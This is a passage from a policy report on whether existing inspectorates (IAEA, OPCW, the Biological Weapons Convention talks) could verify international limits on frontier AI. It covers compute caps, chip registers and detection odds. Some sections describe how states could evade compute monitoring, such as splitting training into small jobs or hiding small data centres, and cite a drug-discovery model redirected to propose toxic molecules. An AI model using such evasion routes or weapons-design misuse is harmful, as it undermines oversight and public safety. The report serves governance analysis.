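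Iran then tried to negotiate over obligations it already had. In August it sent the Agency a draft arrangement that would require inspectors to request each visit to an undamaged plant. For damaged plants, Iran would first write a report and then negotiate. The two sides agreed on a process in Cairo on 9 September. Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran said it would suspend the accord when UN sanctions returned later that month. By November, however, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites.

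| Board decision | For, against, abstaining | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: finds Iran in breach | 19–3–11 | Israeli strikes the next day; Iran's suspension law in July |
| November 2025: demands full compliance | 19–3–12 | Iran formally ends the Cairo accord |
| June 2026: demands urgent access | 21–3–10 | Bombed sites stay closed |
| September 2026: reports Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 | Inspections only at the Bushehr power station |

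The Board's majority grew while its inspectors saw less. The resolutions were not the only cause, because a second war began on 28 February 2026 and also damaged nuclear sites. But the link was direct in November 2025, when Iran's foreign minister announced the end of the Cairo accord and blamed the vote (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The American-backed resolution of September 2026 did no better at securing access. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", and that its president offered verification only as part of a wider diplomatic deal. Russia and China joined Iran in declaring that the referral had no legal basis.

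Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Najafi told the Board in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect. The complaint has some force, since one of the governments that bombed the plants also sponsored the resolutions. The safety argument is weaker. It might excuse a delay in opening a collapsed tunnel, but the Agency has also asked for written reports on Iran's enriched uranium, which require no visit. According to Murphy, the four Western sponsors also said in November that the Director General saw no technical obstacle to inspection.

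Verification has clearly suffered. Nobody outside Iran can account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The IAEA doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan the day before the strikes, or whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

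### Money and the exit

Only a state with something to inspect can resist by refusing access, but any member can withhold its dues. The United States left the WHO in January 2026 without paying what it owed for 2024 and 2025. That month Guterres told UN members that unpaid dues to the UN's regular budget had reached a record of about $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. Like the IAEA and the OPCW, the UN suspends a member's vote only when its arrears reach two years of dues, so a government can underpay or pay late for a long time before it faces any penalty.

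Opponents can also target the budget, as Russia and others did at the OPCW in 2018, when they delayed funding for attribution but failed to block it. Keeping a budget flat is less conspicuous, and states may do it without opposing the task. Hibbs noted in 2014 that IAEA members would not pay for more routine inspections even as the amount of nuclear material grew, and in 2025 the agency's refined state-level method still had to fit within existing resources.

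Leaving is the most drastic step, and the United States has taken it on an unusual scale. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered withdrawal from the WHO, citing its handling of COVID-19, political influence and unfair costs. The same order declared that the amended health regulations and the planned pandemic agreement would not bind the United States, so the WHO's expanding role was one of several grievances. Argentina announced that it would also leave the WHO about two weeks later. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of December 2026. A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed 66 more organizations to leave or stop funding, including the UN climate convention and the International Law Commission. The list omits the IAEA and the OPCW, which suggests that Washington still finds weapons inspectorates useful.

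Iran has not left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a member of its parliament's security committee said after the November 2025 vote that withdrawal was "on the table", according to Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025). The treaty allows members to withdraw on three months' notice, and Iran's safeguards agreement would end if it left. An organization that presses a reluctant member therefore risks losing the access it still has, which in Iran's case is one power station.

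### The argument and its weak points

These cases support an argument against relying on contested enlargements:

1. Inspectors need the cooperation of the state they inspect.
2. States cooperate with inspections they have accepted and seldom with others.
3. A state that contests an enlarged mandate has not accepted it.
4. A contested enlargement therefore yields little inspection.

Treaty bodies can do some of their work without a state's cooperation. The OPCW's investigators attributed several attacks to Syria's air force before they could enter the country, and the IAEA watches Iranian sites on commercial satellite images. Such remote methods suit an event that has left evidence and witnesses abroad, but they are much worse at finding a hidden stock, as the missing plant at Isfahan shows. Force can also secure access for a time, as it did in Iraq, but few governments would fight a war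 or impose an embargo to get inspectors into a building.

Acceptance and cooperation do not always go together. Iran accepted its safeguards agreement half a century ago and now refuses much of what it requires. A shipowner whose government rejected a pollution rule may follow it anyway in order to use foreign ports. Acceptance makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it, and a state can withdraw its acceptance when it thinks the bargain has changed. These exceptions hardly improve the prospects of a body that starts without acceptance.

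Some states also accept a mandate that others contest. The governments that object may not be the ones inspectors want to visit. Russia fought the state-level concept while 53 other countries already had tailored inspection plans. Governments also change, and Syria's new leaders welcomed investigators whom Assad had shut out. A majority that creates a disputed mandate may be preparing for such a change, and in the meantime willing states cooperate.

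Enlarging a mandate over some states' objections yields little inspection inside those states for as long as they object. This limit can be tolerable for chemical weapons, because the industrial plants open to inspection are spread across about 80 of the OPCW's members, most of which cooperate. It is much harder to tolerate for frontier AI, because many of the laboratories that inspectors would most need to see are in the United States, which has told the Security Council that it opposes global governance of AI.

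## AI in chemical and biological weapons: what existing conventions could verify

AI oversight would need the least new law in the field of chemical and biological weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention already ban weapons designed with AI. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The convention's schedules determine what states must declare, but the OPCW tells its members that a chemical intended as a weapon counts as one whether or not it is listed. The definition also covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so the ban applies to a new nerve agent proposed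 by a computer model.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention has the same structure. It bans biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this wording extends the ban to pathogens nobody has discovered yet.

Existing mandates leave inspectors plenty of room to use AI as a tool, for instance to find errors in a country's declarations, but give them very little access to the companies that develop it. A ban on a weapon does not by itself let anyone inspect the software behind it.

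### Is a model "equipment"?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of chemical weapons includes munitions and "any equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of them. Chaudhry and Klein (2024) of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, paraphrase this more loosely in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* as equipment "specifically designed to weaponize toxic chemicals". A model trained to design poisons might fit that paraphrase, but it does not fit the treaty, where "employment" means using the munition. Software that steered a spraying drone could qualify, but software that only proposed the molecule would not, because its work ends long before the weapon is used.

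The biological convention has a similar limit. Its ban on equipment covers only items "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", so it does not cover an AI model that only designs a pathogen.

Supporters of a broader reading can reply that old treaty terms can cover new technology. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held, in a river dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, that generic terms in a long-lasting treaty may change meaning over time. "Equipment" is a generic term, and nothing limits it to hardware. Review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention have also declared by consensus, most recently in 2016, that Article I applies to relevant developments in the life sciences and "in other fields of science". In *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that the treaties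 cover synthetic DNA, relying on evolutionary interpretation and the principle that the rules are neutral between technologies.

The case for covering synthetic DNA is easier to make than the case for covering AI models, because synthetic DNA is a physical material from which someone could build a banned organism. A model would count as "equipment" only if that word now includes software and the model was designed for using a weapon, but developers design most models for drug discovery or general work.

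A better argument rests on the word "develop", since both conventions forbid states to develop the banned weapons, though neither defines the term. A government that used a model to design a new agent for its army would surely be developing a weapon, even before anyone made a sample. The model would then be evidence of a breach, much like a laboratory notebook. A university that used the same software to find out which pesticides are dangerous would be doing permitted research. The difference is the user's intent, which no inspector could determine from the model alone.

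*Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025), from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that treaties banning weapons can fall short when the weapon is a workflow of data, design tools and experiments. The criticism is stronger for verification than for the ban itself, because a state that runs such a workflow for hostile purposes still breaks the law, but inspectors may find no stockpile to count.

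### The duty not to assist

The Chemical Weapons Convention also forbids a state to assist anyone "in any way" to do what the treaty prohibits. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention is similar but worded slightly more narrowly. It forbids transfers of banned items to "any recipient whatsoever", but its clause on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organizations.

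A chemist who explained to a terrorist how to make a nerve agent would clearly be assisting. The same seems true of a government whose own model gave that explanation, at least if officials knew what the model could do and released it anyway. The words "in any way" leave little room to exclude advice that comes from software.

The argument is weaker when a private company runs the model, because the duty binds states and international law does not normally attribute a company's conduct to its government. A court would probably also require the state to have known about the prohibited activity, as the general law on helping another state break its obligations does. A company that sells a general chemistry assistant to millions of customers seldom knows that one of them is planning a weapon. Both conventions also promise members the exchange of scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes, and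 governments of countries with few laboratories would resist a reading that treated ordinary software as suspect.

The conventions apply to companies mainly through national law. Article VII of the chemical convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the state may not do, and to back this with criminal penalties. Article IV of the biological convention obliges states to "prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons. Because "prevent" is stronger than "prohibit", a government that let developers publish models known to have weapons expertise, without requiring safeguards, might be failing in that duty.

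No international body decides whether a state has done enough, but members must tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures they have adopted to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Conference of the States Parties could ask them to include their rules for AI developers. It could rely on its broad power over questions related to the Convention, which it used in 2018 to have the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. States would only be reporting their rules, and the OPCW, like the 1540 committee, could not check whether companies comply.

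### Where OPCW inspectors may go

OPCW inspectors choose sites for routine inspection from those that states declare. States declare facilities that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, and plant sites that generally make more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals a year. AI developers make no chemicals, so states do not declare their sites and routine inspections do not cover them.

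An automated laboratory handles real substances but rarely reaches the declaration thresholds, which negotiators set for industrial plants. A new agent that appears on no schedule may also go undeclared, even though the ban covers it. The general purpose criterion therefore covers much more than the inspection system meant to support it.

| Kind of visit | What starts it | Automated laboratory | AI developer |
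|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | The state's yearly declarations | Rarely, since most work in small quantities | No |
| Challenge inspection | Another member's request, alleging a breach | Yes, anywhere on a member's territory | Possible in law, with little to see |
| Investigation of alleged use | A request after an attack or a threat of one | Only if evidence links it to the attack | Only if evidence links it to the attack |

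The challenge inspection is the broadest power. Any member may demand an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory to resolve a question about possible non-compliance, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, 31 of 41, vote within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. No member has ever requested one. A government that accuses another and finds nothing would be publicly embarrassed and might face a request in return.

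If a member suspected that a rival's army was using a company's model to design a nerve agent, it could request an inspection of the company's offices or data centre. The Council could hardly call the request out of scope, because the Convention's central subject is states developing chemical weapons. The request would be much weaker if the worry was criminals misusing a public chatbot. The requesting state would then have to argue that the other government had broken the Convention by failing to control its companies, which nobody has tried.

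If inspectors reached the building, a rule called managed access would let the inspected state protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Verification Annex's methods include removing sensitive papers, covering computer equipment and "logging off of computer systems". The state must then make every reasonable effort to answer the concern by other means. It may also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the team lands in the country, and the inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Negotiators wrote these rules for chemical plants, where a team can still take samples when the computers are off, but almost everything worth inspecting at an AI company is on the computers.

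An automated laboratory is a more promising target because it has reagents, waste and instruments that inspectors know how to sample. Its records also show who ordered which experiment. But a challenge inspection investigates one accusation about one place, and it could not provide the regular checks needed to oversee a whole industry.

### The OPCW's working group on AI

The OPCW set up a temporary working group on AI under its Scientific Advisory Board. The group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025, according to its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its fifteen members came from fourteen states and worked in universities, the chemical industry and technology companies, or sat on the advisory board. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired the group, which met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai and heard 26 presentations. The European Union helped pay for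 the work. The United States also contributed funding and China hosted the Shanghai meeting, so these two leading AI powers both helped the OPCW study AI.

The report is also a recent official assessment of how AI might help weapons makers. It explains that people who wanted to make chemical weapons used to need long practical experience as well as materials, equipment and suppliers. AI tools now help with planning, which reduces the expertise and time required. The group cites an experiment in which researchers redirected a commercial drug-discovery model, which then proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known agents. These were predictions, and weapons makers would still need materials and equipment.

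Automation could also lower some of those barriers. Cloud laboratories let customers send instructions over the internet to robots that carry out experiments, and a RAND study that the group cites identified fifteen organizations offering them. In self-driving laboratories, software also chooses the next experiment. The group found that these systems are still concentrated in advanced research but are becoming easier to buy and operate. If a customer never handles a chemical, authorities that watch for suspicious purchases will see only part of the activity. The group therefore attaches growing importance to controls on the platforms themselves, such as identity checks, usage logs and screening of requests.

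The group's sixteen recommendations treat AI mostly as a tool. The group wants the secretariat to build a system that digitises and translates declarations and extracts their data, with a human expert approving each record. Other software could look for anomalies, identify chemicals from sensor readings and train inspectors in simulated plants. The group also wants the secretariat to use AI to search for dangerous chemicals missing from the schedules, which could inform the procedure for updating them. For general office work and technical questions, it recommends a chatbot cut off from outside networks.

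The OPCW secretariat needs no new mandate for most of this. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention tells the OPCW to consider using "advances in science and technology" in its verification work. The IAEA adopted environmental sampling on a similar basis. Using AI on open-source information may cause more trouble, because Russia could raise the same objections at the OPCW that it raised to the IAEA's use of outside information.

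The group recommends voluntary contact with AI developers. The secretariat would keep a list of companies that offer chemical planning software, with special attention to tools that require no identity check, and would warn the companies of the risks. It would also list signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries, to help national authorities recognise them. But the companies hold the query records, so authorities would depend on national law for access.

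The group did not recommend a wider mandate for the OPCW. It considered governing the misuse of AI to be outside the organization's mandate, though it thought the OPCW could contribute to certification standards. This judgment by scientists does not bind the Conference. Read literally, it is also too broad, since the OPCW's work covers a state's misuse of AI to develop a chemical weapon. But it accurately describes the limits of the OPCW's power over AI companies.

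### How the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate that could take on AI oversight or inspect sites. A party that suspects another of a violation may ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. States are also supposed to submit yearly confidence-building reports on their laboratories and biodefence work, but many never do, and nobody verifies the reports. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged attacks is separate from the convention and can be used only after a suspected attack.

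From 1995, negotiators tried to fill the gap. An early text of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) would have required each state to send a declaration "to the future Organization", but the organization, the deadline and even the word "verification" were in square brackets, meaning they were not yet agreed. A text of the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1998) also bracketed voluntary visits.

By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It provided for declarations of the most relevant laboratories, visits to randomly chosen sites, investigations of suspected breaches and an organization to run them. In July the United States rejected it and said no changes would make it acceptable. American officials argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat, because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. They also said visits would expose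 biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate, the review conference adjourned for a year, and the group never met again.

Supporters answered that declarations and visits would at least make cheating harder and give governments grounds to ask questions. The main disagreement was whether partial verification is better than none. That question is harder to settle for AI, because the files an inspector would want to read contain the developer's commercial secrets.

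### President Trump's proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that ...". This surprised diplomats because the United States had been reluctant about verification for two decades. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) urged governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details.

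The United States gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the White House issued no plan and that the United States submitted no working paper to the December 2025 talks in Geneva. It held a lunchtime event on 15 December instead. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of "What exactly is AI?" Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested using AI to improve the confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He added that AI might one day support verification measures, but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI.

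DiNanno's list and the speech both treat AI only as a tool, and neither proposes inspecting AI developers. AI could compare reports and find contradictions, but it could not make a state submit a report or open a laboratory, so it would have little to analyze. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly concludes that AI cannot create a verification regime the parties have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and interpret information. In March 2026, SIPRI (2026) found that AI tools had not yet supported reporting under the convention or Resolution 1540.

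The American position in the negotiations has been cautious. In February 2026 the United States proposed that future talks on verification cover only Articles I and II (the ban itself and the destruction of existing stocks), while many delegations wanted a wider scope. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". A year after the speech, *Trump-Xi Summit*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organization in Washington, still described a "leadership vacuum" on AI and biological weapons. At home the administration has been reviving biosecurity work that it had cut, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*.

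### What the current talks have produced

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have been negotiating in a working group since their 2022 review conference. The group's task is to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures", as quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group covers seven topics, including verification, science and national laws, and decides by consensus.

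CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft, either formally or in informal talks. The figure overstates their progress, because every agreement lapses if the whole text fails. Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and delegates still disagree about when the new bodies would need consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

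The draft would create another working group on verification, which would discuss possible measures after the 2027 review conference. Its scope would probably follow Article I. In a United Nations transcript from August, the Dutch facilitator proposes that it cover prohibited activities, agents and toxins, and equipment and means of delivery. AI models could come up under "activities" if a state used them to develop a weapon, but the proposal does not list their developers as a separate subject.

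The draft would also set up a scientific advisory mechanism that reports annually, and AI would be easier to address there. One expert on a panel published by UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested that the mechanism track AI tools for biological design and share its findings with governments, which could use them to find gaps in their own laws. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that any measures to strengthen the convention must cover risks that AI creates. The mechanism could study such risks without any right of entry, much like the UN's scientific panel on AI.

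Others doubt that governments will go further. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The history since 2001 supports this view on inspections. The view is less persuasive on reporting and scientific advice, where even the United States and Iran accepted common wording on confidence-building in August.

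The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, Guterres told delegates that the convention has no way to verify compliance and that AI makes the means of developing biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, wants the 2027 review conference to put some decisions into effect at once, because any that needed a further conference would have to wait until 2032.

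## What AI inspectors would need to see, and what existing inspectorates can do

The biological weapons talks start from a ban, but no treaty limits how anyone trains or uses a general-purpose AI model. Inspectors of frontier AI would have nothing to check until states agreed on a rule, and what they would need to see depends on what that rule restricts.

### Possible limits and the evidence for each

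Most proposals restrict computing power, because chips and data centres are easier to observe than data or algorithms. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the total roughly indicates how capable the model might be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four of them give numbers, with hard caps on training that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. The proposal with the lowest cap would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips.

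Existing laws use similar thresholds but do not provide for independent checks. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, Britain and the United States, under an executive order it has since revoked, all relied on what companies chose to report or submit.

Inspectors could check a cap on training compute by accounting for chip time. Ten thousand H100s running for a month at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 10²⁵ operations. The operator would log every job, and inspectors would re-run parts of a sample of them to check the log. If the unexplained time is too short for a forbidden run, the site passes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this method and its main obstacle. Re-running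 a job means handling the company's code and data, so it has to happen in a computing centre that both sides trust not to leak them.

A rule on who may hold advanced chips would need a register that follows each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips against the register and install cameras. Between visits, servers at known locations could check roughly where a chip is by sending it signals and timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this technique as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

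A rule against releasing dangerous models would require tests that measure how dangerous a model is. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company later released. Secure areas inside some chips can prove which software is running without revealing it, but the versions Ansari reviewed worked on one chip at a time, while large models run on many. Even if inspectors could confirm a model's identity, they would still have to measure its danger, and Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing models too young to verify many important properties.

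Some proposals would also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses reviewing training data and using software to scan every prompt and answer on monitored chips for forbidden work. These checks would expose far more of a company's business than counting its chips.

### What works now and what is still research

| What inspectors want to know | Method | Readiness |
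|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared site holds | Visits, counts, cameras | Available now |
| Whether a site uses as much power as a large data centre | Electricity records | Available now, but does not show what the computers are doing |
| Where chips are between visits | Register, signal timing | Near term |
| Whether a job trains an AI model | Software that classifies power and network patterns | Works when the operator cooperates |
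| How many operations a chip has performed | Tamper-resistant meter in the chip | Research |
| Whether the log of jobs is true | Re-running samples, cryptographic proof of training | Research |
| Whether the tested model is the released one | Secure processing across many chips | Research |
| What employees know | Whistleblower programmes, interviews | Available now, with uncertain results |

Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. A meter in the chip, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), they describe six largely independent layers of checks, three using hardware and three using people, and think each could eventually verify compliance on its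 own. But they expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until research advances.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic at the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would avoid fitting a device to every chip. The recordings would provide raw evidence for checking an operator's claims, but only at sites inspectors already know about.

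Scher and Thiergart note that greater access can often replace missing technology. For instance, inspectors can count chips in person because on-chip location verification is not yet available. This makes an early agreement more feasible technically but still difficult politically, because it would have to rely on people inside data centres, the kind of access states are most reluctant to grant.

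### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA has long combined many incomplete sources of evidence, so its methods could offer ideas for AI inspectors. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the Agency uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. They draw on what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as news reports or tips from governments. The Agency compares these sources, so to go undetected, a false declaration has to match evidence that the state does not control.

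For each tool, Krawec looked for an equivalent that could monitor AI models or computing hardware, then assessed how hard it would be to build, whether it needed several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year. The study discusses three tools in detail.

Krawec rates the Agency's open-source database as the easiest to copy. The database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. An AI version could gather model releases, patents and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

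Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States already tell the IAEA about some trade and research beyond what their agreements require, and AI companies already publish documents describing their models' abilities and risks. Companies could also report incidents, known misuse and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, but they could stop whenever reporting became inconvenient.

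The inventory list receives the lowest of the three ratings. Nuclear plants submit an itemised account of their material, and data centres could do the same for chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec thinks the idea is sound but impractical for now because no central body has the power to demand such lists.

These ratings measure how easily inspectors could start using a tool, not how much it would prove. A database of public information reveals little about a company that keeps quiet, whereas a confidential inventory would let inspectors check their own counts against the company's. No body currently receives such inventories. That is the only obstacle an existing inspectorate could remove, provided that states required their companies to report. Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material directly and would not work for AI, which has no equivalent substance.

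### Why chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium

Nuclear inspectors can weigh nuclear material, identify it by its radiation, and work out how much is missing. In June 2026 the IAEA could not verify 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Inspectors knew the amount because they had measured the material before they lost access to it.

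Arms inspectors have also relied on physical measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no measurement that would reveal a harmful AI system in advance and that experts would generally accept.

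Anyone with access to a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can copy the model. The next stocktaking would reveal a theft of plutonium, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a company had locked up its dangerous model without learning whether copies existed elsewhere.

Inspectors also can't identify AI training from power use alone, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. An operator could also hide a large run by splitting it into smaller ones. One analysis found that the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, could appear as 58 separate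 jobs of 10²² operations each. Developers have trained smaller models across several continents over ordinary internet connections, and in one case the sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

Chips are easier to control because they are physical and come from very few factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies supply the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for some years. Ansari worries that the chance to use it may pass before the research methods are ready, partly because China is building its own industry.

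The comparison with uranium is still loose. For decades, the IAEA has used eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount that could make a bomb, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a model needs. A developer can also improve an existing model using less than one per cent of the computing power that originally trained it, or use a large model to train a smaller one. Any limit based on chips would therefore need frequent revision, and tests of what models can do would have to supplement it.

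### Random visits to declared sites

Suppose a state declares 200 data centres, five of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 30 chosen at random. They miss every offender if all five are among the 170 sites they skip. The chance of that is

(170 × 169 × 168 × 167 × 166) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.44

so they have about a 56 per cent chance of reaching at least one site in breach. If the same five sites went on cheating and the inspectors drew a fresh sample of 30 the next year, the chance over both years would rise to about 81 per cent. To reach 90 per cent in a single year, they would need 74 visits.

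The chance of catching a violation depends heavily on how many sites are involved. If only one of the 200 sites is in violation, 30 visits have a 15 per cent chance of reaching it, and a state planning a single forbidden training run might need only one site. Inspectors could improve the odds by choosing the largest data centres more often.

Inspectors may also visit an offending site and miss the breach. If they noticed it on only half of such visits, the 56 per cent would fall to about 32 per cent. Better tools for reading logs and identifying jobs could therefore improve detection as much as many extra visits would.

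### Sites that nobody declares

If the five offending data centres are missing from the state's list, random visits to listed sites will never find them. As the IAEA learned in Iraq, inspectors have to check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and usually needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe software that found every data centre above ten megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s often uses the same cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

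At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but one month to reach 10²⁴, the lowest of the proposed caps. Enforcing the strictest agreements would therefore mean finding sites that satellites can't pick out reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a state trying to conceal a site might hide 10,000 H100s or more, though 100,000 would be difficult. They caution that their ten-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

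Tracking chips would help more than searching for buildings. If every new chip entered a register at the factory, inspectors would only have to look for hidden chips made before the agreement. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world already had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain untraced. Whistleblowers could help find large secret sites, which take many people to build and run, but small sites need few.

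### Staff, money and laboratories

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget for 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million |
| Share for verification | €171.4 million | €33.2 million |
| Recent or planned inspection work | More than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024 | 210 industry inspections in 2026, 241 in 2027 |
| Unpaid dues | €124.2 million for 2025 | 32 members in arrears |

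The IAEA's figures come from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), the agency's summary of its safeguards work in 2024, and an EU statement on unpaid dues, which were nearly a third of what members owed for the year. The OPCW's figures come from the budget decision its members adopted (OPCW, 2025).

The IAEA's safeguards department has around 870 staff, about 275 of whom regularly inspect sites, according to an IAEA bulletin. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Thirty data-centre visits, each by a team of four for five days, would take 600 days, or about four per cent of that total. The 2026 verification budget is roughly €57,000 for each field activity, including the supporting analysts and laboratories. At that rate, the 30 visits would cost about €1.7 million.

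The visits look affordable, but the staff and equipment, which neither organization has, would be expensive. An AI inspectorate would need engineers who understand chips and data centres, security specialists and people who can test models. It would also need a chip register, a secure computing centre for re-running jobs, and monitoring devices that inspected states trust. Some proposals include stationing inspectors permanently at large sites, which would cost far more than occasional visits.

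Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has much money to spare. IAEA members refused to raise its 2026 and 2027 budgets in line with inflation, cutting €51 million from what the secretariat had proposed for the two years. IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists, among the Agency's needs in its own field, replacement instruments for the laboratories that analyse environmental samples, more laboratory capacity, and software for advanced analysis. IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop* shows that the Agency is studying AI, but as a tool for its nuclear work. The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026, fewer than was usual before the Covid-19 pandemic, and India, in its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), pressed the secretariat to return to 241.

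The two inspectorates have working procedures that an AI body could copy. Both send samples to approved laboratories in several countries, and the OPCW has more than one laboratory analyse evidence from an alleged attack, so no single government controls the result. National institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute could test models in a similar network. OPCW inspectors may also interview plant staff, one of the methods that Baker and colleagues consider closest to ready. But a representative of the inspected state sits in, which would discourage an employee from reporting a violation.

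### Trade secrets

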